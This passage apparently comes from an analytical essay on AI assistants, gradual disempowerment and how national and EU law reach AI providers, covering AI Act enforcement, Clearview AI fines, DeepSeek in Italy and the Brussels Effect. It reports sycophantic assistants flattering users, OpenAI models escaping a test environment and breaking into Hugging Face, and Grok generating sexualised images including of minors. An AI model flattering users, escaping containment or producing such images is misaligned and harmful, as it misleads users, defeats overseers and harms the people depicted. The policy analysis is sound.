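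1. The assistant has a billion weekly users, slightly fewer than ChatGPT.
2. One in 100 of them discusses a personal conflict with it in a given week.
3. The change leads one in 100 of those people to apologise when they otherwise would not have done so.
4. Nobody responds by taking their conflicts to a different assistant.

Only the number of users is close to a measured figure, and the other numbers are invented for illustration. Under these assumptions, 10 million people discuss a conflict each week and 100,000 of them make an extra apology, or about 5.2 million extra apologies a year. A trial would need tens of thousands of participants to reliably detect an effect this small.

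Suppose a country where the assistant has 20 million users passes a law with the same aim. About 200,000 of these users discuss a conflict each week, so the law would have to make half of them apologise to match the provider's total. Few laws have such a large effect on private behaviour. If both measures did the same good per person affected, the provider's would do far more good overall.

The same multiplication applies to mistakes. If half of the additional apologies came from people who had done nothing wrong, perhaps because a controlling partner had convinced them they were at fault, the change would cause 50,000 unwarranted apologies a week. The estimate also assumes that nobody switches assistants, which is optimistic given how much participants liked the sycophantic one. If a fifth of users took their conflicts elsewhere and got the old kind of advice, the total would fall from 100,000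 additional apologies a week to 80,000.

### Why the gains may not add up

It makes sense to add up apologies because each one can do some good by itself. Influence over society is different, as the definition of situational disempowerment shows. Sharma and colleagues wanted a definition that could apply to anyone, including a prisoner, a millionaire and a patient with a life-threatening diagnosis. Each can be empowered in this sense by understanding their situation and acting on their own values within it. They also accept that someone can be fully empowered while the world stays far from what she values, such as a person who wants lasting friendships and works at them, but whose friends move away or have other priorities.

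An assistant could eliminate situational disempowerment in a country where AI did nearly all the work. Its users would see what was happening to them and respond according to their values, but they couldn't pressure employers by striking, because no employer would need them. Better conversations with an assistant would not restore the dependence on human work that, according to Kulveit and colleagues, gives people much of their influence.

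Kulveit and colleagues propose several remedies for gradual disempowerment, including human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. Providers could do only a little of this on their own.

Design changes could do the most for human oversight. A provider could train its model to recommend rather than decide when an employer asks it whom to dismiss, or make an AI agent wait for a person's approval before moving money. But customers who found this inconvenient could buy from a competitor or run an open-weight model. A provider also cannot ensure that people properly review decisions before approving them. An employer might expect one clerk to approve 500 decisions an hour, and only the employer, or a law that binds the employer, can give the clerk enough time to read them and the authority to refuse.

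A voluntary rule requiring strict oversight would put the companies that followed it at a competitive disadvantage, whereas a law could at least bind their domestic competitors too. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely supervise AI labour once it became too fast, extensive and complex to follow. If they are right, even a legal duty to oversee it would mostly lead people to sign off on work they couldn't properly check.

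A provider cannot tax AI revenue. It could give away some of its profits, but it cannot make its competitors do the same, and if it raised its prices to pay for this, some customers would leave. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employing people involves income tax, social security contributions and minimum wages, while using AI involves few equivalent costs. This gives employers a reason to replace people even where the AI is no better at the job. Only a state can change those costs for a whole market, though a state that acts alone may lose business to others.

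A tax could keep people comfortable without giving them much say, which would still be relative disempowerment. It could also make a government resemble a rentier state, and so worsen one of the problems it was meant to solve. Much would depend on who controlled the money, which would have to be settled through constitutions and elections.

Property and company law determine whether an AI system can own land or shares. A provider could make it harder for its models to control assets by refusing to connect them to bank accounts and trading platforms. But a company with human shareholders could still let another provider's model choose its investments, suppliers and staff. People would legally own the assets but make few of the decisions about them, so a ban on AI ownership would also need rules about who makes those decisions.

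Providers are better placed to help with measurement, which Kulveit and colleagues also recommend. Only Anthropic had the data for the study of Claude conversations, so outsiders could not have done it without the company's cooperation. But even a provider with perfect records of its conversations would not know what share of a country's income goes to workers, or whether ministers read the advice they sign.

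### Influence through the people who run institutions

However, institutions consist of people, many of whom now use AI assistants. A voter may ask one to explain a referendum, an official may use one to summarise consultation responses, and a manager may ask one whether to automate a department. If better design helped these people reason more clearly, their individual gains might together change institutions indirectly.

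Jedlička offers some theoretical support for this, arguing that societies respond to AI according to how people interpret it, and that competing interpretations can lead to coalitions, political demands and collective action. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail can make it fail even if its finances are sound. If people increasingly form their views of AI by talking to AI assistants, the design of those assistants could affect whether people organise against losing their jobs or regard the loss as inevitable.

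Some evidence suggests that assistants have begun to play a part in public life. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in the online magazine *Pimlico Journal*, which concluded from sudden increases in certain phrases that British MPs were almost certainly using ChatGPT to write speeches. Even if this is correct, it does not show that ChatGPT changed what the MPs wanted to say. Some users in the Claude study repeatedly asked the assistant to judge public figures and institutions, and accepted its answers without question.

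A 2023 experiment led by Maurice Jakesch provides more direct evidence. People who wrote with a language model that favoured one side of an issue expressed opinions closer to that side. Design can therefore affect the political opinions people express in writing. But none of these studies measured whether such changes in users' opinions affected decisions by a parliament, a ministry or a company. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning officials to differently designed assistants and comparing the officials' recommendations on the same case.

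Such an effect would also face opposition from companies that gain from replacing people, which would have the motive and the growing wealth to push governments and culture the other way.

Clearer thinking may also make no difference to someone with little choice. A manager might be deciding whether to replace 40 customer service staff with AI. A sycophantic assistant would tell her the plan is brilliant, while a better one would ask what she thinks she owes her staff and help her work out the costs. She might then decide that she would rather keep them, but replace them anyway because a competitor has already done so and cut its prices. The better assistant would have improved her reasoning without giving her more options. It might matter more to a legislator deciding how to vote on a tax on AI revenue, because that vote could change the options of every manager in the country.

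## What national law can reach and enforce

A company that owes a tax on AI revenue may keep its staff and money outside the country that imposes the tax. Whether the state can make it pay depends on jurisdiction, which is a state's authority over people and events. International lawyers distinguish three parts of it:

- jurisdiction to prescribe, the authority to make rules that apply to someone;
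- jurisdiction to adjudicate, the authority of courts to hear a case and decide it;
- jurisdiction to enforce, the authority to compel obedience, for example by seizing money or closing an office.

A state can apply its laws to far more companies than it can punish. Suppose Chile required AI assistants by law to hand personal decisions back to users. The law could cover any assistant available in Chile, including one run from California, and a Chilean court could fine the company running it. But Chilean officials could not collect the fine in San Francisco without help from American authorities. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but may not exercise their power on another state's territory without permission.

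### An argument from the early internet

Lawyers had a similar dispute about websites in the 1990s. In *Law and Borders* (1996), David Johnson and David Post argued that territorial law does not fit the internet. They gave four reasons why borders make sense offline. A government has physical power over the people inside its borders, most acts mainly affect people nearby, residents can have a say in the laws that bind them, and crossing a border warns people that the rules may change. They thought these reasons no longer applied online, because a website is available everywhere. If every country could regulate every site, each operator would also have to obey every country's laws. Johnson and Post wanted governments to treat cyberspace as a separate place and leave much of its rule-making to the people who ran and used its networks.

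Jack Goldsmith replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) that people online are still in real places, and that states had long dealt with harm arriving from abroad by post or telephone. He accepted that a state can rarely punish an operator with no people or property on its territory. But it can act against local users, seize local assets and put pressure on intermediaries, such as internet service providers and banks. These measures can work without stopping everyone, because many people will give up a forbidden service if it becomes more expensive or awkward to use. Goldsmith also thought that few operators would have to obey every country's laws, because they could ignore those of countries where they had no people or property.

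Goldsmith's argument fits the largest AI providers better than Johnson and Post's does, because these companies sell subscriptions abroad, have foreign offices and can usually tell which country a user is in. But Johnson and Post were right that operators would write many of the rules people live with online. A provider writes such a rule when it decides how its assistant answers questions about break-ups.

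### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, uses the authority to prescribe very broadly. Article 2 applies it to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to organisations in the EU that use AI professionally. It also covers providers and professional users outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff points out. A firm in Singapore that ranks job applicants for an employer in Paris could therefore come under the Act without an office in Europe. The Act exempts military, national security and private uses.

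The duties start at different times. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the timetable as changed by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. Each maximum fine below is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

| Applies from | Main rules | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including manipulative techniques and emotion recognition at work | €35 million or 7% |
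| August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Documentation, copyright and risk duties for providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| August 2026 | Chatbots must identify themselves as automated, and deepfakes need a label | €15 million or 3% |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and education | €15 million or 3% |
| August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | €15 million or 3% |

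A provider with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, but the rules now in force do little about the scripts that some Claude users relied on. The ban on manipulative techniques is unlikely to cover a message that the user requested and chose to send. The duty to identify a chatbot as a machine is unlikely to help much, since such labels made little difference in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

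The high-risk rules could do more about gradual disempowerment. They cover AI used to recruit and manage workers, such as a system that helps an employer reject a job applicant, and they require a system's design to let people oversee it effectively. But the Omnibus delayed these rules. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities face stricter terms.

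The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also applies to ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald, who regards the Digital Services Act as the primary framework for risks arising from ChatGPT's design and use. That law does not regulate how OpenAI trains the underlying model, which the AI Act covers.

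### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk to society, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays a Politico report. WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company and cut it off from the EU market.

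The office began by requesting information rather than imposing fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

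It is too early to call this weak enforcement, because a regulator normally has to gather evidence before it can punish anyone. But a gap became visible in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises, it was unclear whether the office could act against OpenAI over the break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

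The office also has few staff for the work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that oversees the most advanced models, and the *New York Times* reported about 40 two months later. WTOP News carried a report of 38 additional staff in July, but the later count suggests that the unit had not doubled. The whole office employs about 145 people, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, which also cites a researcher's estimate that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150. The EU's fixed salaries make it hard to compete with AI companies for specialists. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. But it can now draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

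A smaller state would find this even harder. Evaluating a model takes roughly the same skill and effort whether the result protects five million people or the EU's 450 million or so. The EU's unit of 36 has one official for every 12.5 million residents, a ratio that would give a country of five million less than half an official. To examine models as closely as the EU does, that country would have to spend about 90 times as much per resident or rely on other regulators' findings. Even in the EU, delays in setting up national authorities were one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Poorer countries have less money to recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

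Enforcement depends on a regulator's staff and budget, and also on whether the provider cares about losing the market. In 2024 Nigeria's competition regulator fined Meta $220 million over its treatment of users' data. Nigeria's population of more than 200 million gave the regulator some bargaining power, but Meta responded in court filings that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. A provider could make the same threat to a country with a few million users with less to lose. The EU market is much harder to abandon, but the EU faces pressure from the US government. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a competition law in July 2026, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

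### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has a longer record of enforcement. It has applied since 2018 and also covers many companies outside the EU. Czerniawski (2024), as summarised in AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), found that regulators have persistently struggled to enforce the GDPR beyond the member states. He expects the AI Act to face similar limits.

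The clearest example is Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search service, mainly to police forces. It says it has more than 60 billion images. European regulators found that it had no right to process the faces of people in their countries and fined it repeatedly.

| Country | Fine | Date | Reported response or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
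| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | May 2022 | Clearview is still contesting the fine |
| Greece | €20 million | July 2022 | Unpaid, according to the privacy group noyb |
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 | Unpaid in April 2025, and the data had not been deleted |
| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million | October 2022 and 2023 | Clearview sent no proof of compliance |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | September 2024 | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |

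TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI* reports that, according to noyb, Clearview has not paid the EU fines. Accounts differ on why France imposed the second fine. IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* attributes it to Clearview's failure to provide proof of compliance, while an AFP report in Fortune (2024) says Clearview had not paid the first.

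The fines were large for a company of Clearview's size. CPO Magazine cites estimates that put its turnover at between $1 million and $5 million a year, so a single fine of €20 million would exceed four years' revenue. But raising the fine does not put more pressure on a company that doesn't intend to pay. Clearview said it had no place of business or customers in the EU, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M*, which left regulators with little to seize.

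Guido Scorza of the Italian data protection authority hoped that an American judge might eventually order Clearview to comply. In Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*, he also regretted that there was no international convention for enforcing such decisions. American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' fines. Noyb has tried a different route by filing a criminal complaint in Austria, which could make Clearview's executives personally liable. European police could then act against executives who travel to Europe, even if regulators cannot collect money from the company.

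British judges are still deciding whether the UK regulator, the ICO, had authority over Clearview. A tribunal ruled in October 2023 that it did not and quashed the fine. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal largely sided with the ICO, holding that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents and that selling to foreign police did not exempt the company (the regulator's own account, ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge over three days in October 2026 (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026).

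If the regulator wins, it will establish its authority to make rules for Clearview, but it will still need a way to collect the money. Courts elsewhere have recognized similar authority. BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026) reports that in February 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld findings that Clearview had broken the province's privacy law, and that this law can apply even to a company that has stopped doing business there.

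European law has probably still had some effect on Clearview. The company never fully launched in Europe, and regulators could punish any local body that used its service. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police for using it. Goldsmith had recommended this approach, which can protect Swedes from searches by their own police but does not remove their faces from a database in the United States.

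EU regulators can act more easily against the providers of the most popular assistants than against companies with no business in Europe. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have offices in Ireland and paying customers across the EU. Ireland's regulator fined Google €403 million in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026).

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Chinese companies behind the AI assistant DeepSeek had many users in Europe but, unlike Google, no office there. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked them what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy.

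Italy could not inspect servers in China, but Apple and Google, the kind of intermediaries Goldsmith had in mind, do business in Italy and have a reason to obey its regulators. Berlin's data protection commissioner tried the same approach in June 2025 by reporting DeepSeek's app to both companies as illegal content.

The order does not seem to have stopped Italians from using DeepSeek's website. In Similarweb's estimates for September 2026, the site's share of visits was slightly higher in Italy than in the United Kingdom, though lower than in Germany. These estimates leave out phone apps, so they can't show how much the removal from the app stores reduced use.

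A state can go further by requiring internet service providers to block a site, or banks to refuse payments to its owner. Users can often get round these measures with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country, or with an app store account registered abroad. They can also look for another website that runs the same model, which is easy for DeepSeek because its models are open-weight. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, yet the ChatGPT site received more Russian visits than DeepSeek's in September 2026. Some of those visitors may have seen only a notice that the service was unavailable, but probably not all.

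Blocking can still reduce use considerably, since many people will switch to a similar product rather than look for a way around the block. It works less well as a remedy for disempowerment, because it does not improve the assistant for those who keep using it and takes away whatever help other users were getting. A provider that has lost a market also has less reason to do what the regulator there wants. The threat of a block may therefore achieve more than the block itself, if the company values the market.

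### When few countries adopt a rule

A state's AI rules might put it at a disadvantage even if it enforces them perfectly at home. According to Kulveit and colleagues, restricting AI usually means giving up something valuable, and companies will try harder to evade restrictions that cost them more. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, partly because countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't.

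Compound growth could quickly open a gap between countries. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. The first requires human approval for important business decisions and grows by 2% a year, while the second lets AI systems decide and grows by 5%. After 20 years the second economy is almost 80% larger. These growth rates are invented, and no one knows whether removing people from decisions would add three percentage points, or anything at all. If human review prevented expensive mistakes, the first country might grow faster.

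The argument also applies much more to some rules than to others. A country that stopped assistants from flattering their users would lose very little output, so it could act alone. Strict oversight of AI labour would reduce output more. A tax on AI use would fall in between. The state could charge foreign and domestic providers the same rate at home, but its exporters would still face higher costs than their rivals abroad.

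Governments already worry about acting alone. According to the *New York Times* report, the European Commission's leaders had not decided by September 2026 whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because doing so might hurt Europe if other countries did not follow. Fears about competitiveness had also slowed the AI Act. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that when states' rules differ, companies can move to wherever the law suits them, but they also have to deal with a fragmented market. He expects this to push states with similar interests to agree on common rules in small groups, while rivalry over AI makes wider agreement difficult.

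Companies sometimes apply EU requirements everywhere they operate, which spreads the rules beyond the EU and is known as the Brussels Effect. Where they don't, states need a treaty to extend a rule across borders. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. China had not taken part in the negotiations. The treaty binds signatories only if they also ratify it.

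These states must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty mentions individual autonomy and people's ability to form opinions freely, so it bears on both kinds of disempowerment. However, its duties apply in full only to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations or take other measures to address the risks. National security is exempt. States must report regularly on what they have done, but they face no fine or trade penalty if they do too little.

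The treaty therefore does little to solve the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It doesn't limit how much work or decision-making a country may hand over to AI, and a state that expects to gain from doing so can stay out. A stricter agreement would need to include the countries where the largest AI providers are based. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed the initiative. But Uuk reports that the US government opposes international regulation because it fears the effect on innovation.

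A narrower treaty, in which states agreed only to collect each other's fines, might be easier to reach because they would not first have to agree on every rule for AI. It could address Scorza's complaint that he had no convention to help him enforce a decision against Clearview. States would still have to trust one another's regulators, and the United States would have to help foreign authorities collect money from American companies.

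## When one jurisdiction's law changes the product everywhere

A rule can spread to other countries without a treaty if providers choose to apply it there. Suppose the EU required assistants to hand personal decisions back to users. OpenAI would have to change ChatGPT for people in Paris. It could keep the old version for people in Lima, or it might decide that a single version for everyone was cheaper. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules to customers elsewhere, and de jure when other governments copy those rules into their own laws.

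### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's theory sets five conditions for the de facto effect:

1. The market is so large that companies would rather obey its rules than leave.
2. Regulators have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
3. The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is legal almost everywhere.
4. Companies can't escape the rules by moving, because the rules apply wherever the customers are.
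5. Separate versions for different markets are impossible or too expensive to maintain.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies these conditions to the first draft of the AI Act. It estimates that the EU accounts for 5% to 20% of worldwide AI spending, enough to keep most large companies in the market. Companies also can't avoid the Act by moving abroad, since it applies to foreign providers too.

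Siegmann and Anderljung also rated the EU's regulatory capacity highly. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) did too, citing the EU's decades of experience with product safety. Both assessments came before the AI Office had to enforce the Act with a few dozen people overseeing the most advanced models. Siegmann and Anderljung accept that companies may ignore a rule even inside the EU if they don't expect it to be enforced, in which case there is no compliant product to spread.

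Almada and Radu consider the Act strict on prohibited practices, high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. It requires little more than disclosure for most other systems, and some countries have proposed tougher rules for particular uses, such as recommender systems.

Whether a company can afford separate versions of a product depends on how deep the required change goes. Siegmann and Anderljung describe the split between versions as a fork in the development process. If a rule affects the data used to train a model, the fork comes early, and the company has to train, test and maintain two models. If the rule affects only the interface, the fork comes late and costs little. When driver-assistance rules changed in Europe, Tesla limited Autopilot there with a software update and left its cars elsewhere as they were.

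### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung express the company's decision as a comparison of profits. By this stage the company has decided to stay in the EU and has paid for a version that complies. It can sell the same version to customers elsewhere or keep a separate one for them. A single version is more profitable if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

where

- R₁ and R₂ are the revenue outside the EU from the compliant and the non-compliant version;
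- V₁ and V₂ are the compliance costs of each version that grow with the number of customers, such as the wages of people who review decisions;
- F is the fixed cost of making the separate version comply with other countries' laws;
- D is the extra cost of building and running two products.

Rearranging the terms gives

(R₂ − R₁) + (V₁ − V₂) < F + D

A company should apply a rule worldwide if the profit it would lose abroad by giving everyone the compliant version is smaller than the cost of keeping separate versions. This assumes that a product legal in the EU is legal everywhere else. The cost of separate versions should also include the cost of criticism, because customers may resent a double standard. Campaigners have criticised Nestlé, for example, for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries.

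Whether a provider applies an EU rule worldwide depends heavily on the rule. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 100 million users in the EU and 900 million elsewhere, and makes a profit of $20 a year from each, so its profit outside the EU is $18 billion. An EU rule requiring a label that tells users they are talking to a machine would drive away very few people. A rule requiring the assistant to stop flattering users would make them use it less.

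| Rule and how the provider complies | Profit lost abroad per year | Cost of separate versions per year | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, nobody objects to a double standard | $1.8 million (0.01%) | $0.5 million | EU only |
| Label, a double standard costs $3 million in goodwill | $1.8 million (0.01%) | $3.5 million | Worldwide |
| Less flattery, through system instructions | $360 million (2%) | $2 million | EU only |
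| Less flattery, through a separately trained model | $360 million (2%) | $200 million | EU only |
| The same, but users mind less | $180 million (1%) | $200 million | Worldwide |

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot. This notice costs almost nothing, but companies won't necessarily show it worldwide, because they can also limit it to the EU at almost no cost by using IP addresses to estimate where users are. Siegmann and Anderljung reach the same conclusion. They see a modest chance that the notice will appear elsewhere, mainly if customers come to regard hiding a chatbot as dishonest. A 2018 California law requires some bots to identify themselves, but Siegmann and Anderljung found no study of whether companies also labeled their bots outside the state.

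Whether a provider stays in a country depends first on the size of the market. If Chile, with 10 million users, imposed the rule on flattery and the provider needed a separately trained model to comply, its Chilean profit would fall from $200 million to $196 million. The second model would cost $200 million, so the provider would do better to leave. Applying the rule worldwide would cost even more, because the provider would lose 2% of its profit everywhere else, or $396 million. The same provider makes $2 billion in the EU, so it would stay there. Some American newspapers made a similar calculation about Europe when the GDPR took effect in 2018, and blocked European readers.

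### Why rules on users' judgement may stay at home

A rule that protects people from an assistant's influence is likely to cost the provider more abroad than a label does. Participants in the live chat run by Cheng and colleagues said they were about 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic assistant than to the disapproving one. They reported only an intention, but if even a tenth of that difference showed up in profit, the provider in the example would lose 1.3%, or $234 million. It would then be cheaper for the provider to train a separate model for Europe.

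Criticism is also less likely to change the result. Anyone can see that a label is missing in Peru, but a slightly more flattering assistant would be hard to notice without a test comparing its answers across countries.

The loss could be smaller than these experiments suggest. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o from everyone, although no law required it, so the company evidently didn't think that pleasing users in the short term was always good for business. People might come to prefer an honest assistant, and Siegmann and Anderljung expect compliance with EU rules to attract some customers as a sign of quality. But providers have reason to make profitable changes even without a law. The Brussels Effect makes a difference only for changes that reduce a company's profit, but by less than offering a second version would.

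The loss also depends on competition, because users can leave only if another assistant offers what they miss. Siegmann and Anderljung observe that when a few companies dominate a market, they can more easily adopt one standard together, so none loses customers to the others. Google and Facebook both applied the EU's voluntary code on online hate speech worldwide. A few companies also dominate consumer chatbots, but any one of them could attract users outside the EU by keeping its chatbot's old behaviour there.

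How the provider makes the change matters almost as much. In the example, separate system instructions are worthwhile if applying the rule abroad would cost more than about 0.01% of profit there, while a separately trained model is worthwhile only above about 1.1%. A rule that forces changes to the original training data is therefore the most likely to spread. But providers shape flattery and advice-giving mostly in post-training, or adjust them through instructions, so they can often make two versions from the same base model fairly late in development. They also already serve different models to free users, subscribers and businesses, so one more version is less of a burden.

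Features are even easier to vary by region, because a provider can geoblock them by checking an IP address, an app store account or a billing address. Siegmann and Anderljung expect these checks to cost little unless regulators punish companies for every mistake. A user with a VPN may get the wrong version, but the provider usually only has to make a reasonable effort. If a European law required an assistant to have a button that turns off its memory, or to pause before drafting a message to an ex-partner, the provider could add that feature in Europe and nowhere else.

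Rules against gradual disempowerment have weaker ways of spreading. Human oversight adds a cost to every hiring decision, so a multinational employer that obeys the AI Act in Lyon saves on wages by not providing that oversight in Dallas. A company can pay a tax on AI revenue in one country without changing anything elsewhere, so the tax spreads only if other countries' legislatures copy it.

A rule that makes providers look for harm may affect products in more countries than one that makes them remove it. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a company that discovers a fault through a risk assessment required in the EU may feel compelled to fix it everywhere, partly because an American court could ask why it ignored a known problem. Testing is also mostly a fixed cost. A duty to measure sycophancy in Europe could therefore help users in Peru even if a duty to reduce it did not. But the same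 fear of lawsuits could also lead companies to make their European products different enough that the findings don't apply elsewhere.

### Evidence from earlier EU laws

The GDPR is the usual example of a digital law that spread. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis in which Jeremy Colvin found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to move it to another service. The GDPR guarantees these rights only to people it covers, so many companies seem to have found it easier to maintain one policy than two.

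But a single count made after the law took effect can't show how many websites would have offered these rights anyway. Some companies may also have been preparing for California's 2018 privacy law, which was due to take effect in 2020. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) lists that law, along with Brazil's of 2020, among those the GDPR inspired, so EU-style rights may have spread partly through a second legislature rather than through companies' own choice. Offering erasure to everyone is also unlikely to cost a website much unless many visitors use it.

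The Digital Services Act is a closer comparison for assistants, because it affects how platforms moderate and recommend content. Before the law took effect, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that most of it would have only a weak effect outside Europe, since companies could cheaply offer a different service there and might gain a lot by not complying elsewhere. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, describes US companies redesigning only their European services after the law, but names no companies.

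TikTok and Meta's response to the Digital Services Act fits the prediction well. In 2023 they announced that European users could turn off recommendations based on their own behaviour, as the Act requires, but they did not extend the option worldwide. The option gives people more control over what they see, and probably makes the apps less engaging for those who use it. The companies could also switch it on by region.

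### Citing the AI Act and obeying it

Early evidence about the AI Act comes mainly from what companies write about themselves. In *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13% had a formal framework for governing AI. Of the companies with a framework, 53% referred to the AI Act, and 47% of those that referred to it were headquartered outside the EU. American companies made up 35% of that non-EU group.

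Multiplying these percentages gives only about 96 companies outside the EU, or roughly 3% of the sample. The foundation calls the effect visible but not yet broad. Hajdari says these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but that can't be right for all of them, because foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU have to comply. Some may cite the Act simply because it binds them.

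A company can cite the Act in a policy document without changing a product. The foundation's data don't compare what users in different countries get, but they give some idea of how much companies do in practice. Only 12.4% of them worldwide had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Citing the Act may still be a first step, since the non-EU companies that did so were more likely than EU companies to have a clear strategy and board oversight.

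Crum thinks it is too early to judge whether the Act is setting a global standard, and doubts that it will do so in the way Bradford describes. He argues that nobody yet knows how best to regulate AI, and that many of the Act's rules set out procedures that regulators still have to fill in. He expects the EU and other governments to watch one another's experiments and borrow what seems to work, which political scientists call experimentalist governance. He adds that the US government's hostility to EU regulation of American companies has made a worldwide standard less likely.

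### When the gaps spread too

Almada and Radu worry about the AI Act becoming a global standard. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed methods from product-safety law. Those methods suit machines that might injure someone, because engineers can multiply the likelihood of an injury by its severity. They work less well for protecting rights and democracy, especially when a practice does little harm each time but a lot in total.

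Much of the disempowerment that assistants might cause would consist of small harms to many people. An assistant that makes each of a billion users slightly surer that they were right in an argument barely harms any one of them, so a risk assessment based on the harm to each user could reasonably rate it as safe. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that the draft had the same limit, because it judged risk by harm to specific individuals and did not try to reduce small harms to large numbers of people.

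Almada and Radu call the spread of such weaknesses the Brussels side-effect. If people assume that any product meeting EU standards respects users' rights, developers may pay less attention to whatever the standards leave out. Governments with few technical experts may also copy the Act, including its gaps, though Almada and Radu think this is less likely because most states have wider powers than the EU and can add their own rules. They also criticise the EU for trying to bring the Council of Europe's AI treaty closer to the Act, when the treaty could have covered what the Act does not.

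This prediction predates the Act's adoption, and nobody has measured whether developers neglect other harms once they meet its standards. The prediction also depends on a strong Brussels Effect. If Crum is right that governments will choose which parts of the Act to copy, they can leave out the ones that don't work.

### Grok in January 2026

People can use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on his social network X by mentioning its account in a post. In late 2025 and early 2026, users discovered that it would undress people in photographs if they typed a request such as "remove her clothes". X displayed many of the results publicly.

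The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January (444, *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata*, 2026). Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The French non-profit AI Forensics studied posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing. Most of these people were women, and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger (Computer Weekly, *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 2026). AI Forensics used Google's Gemini to judge ages, so the 2% figure is rough.

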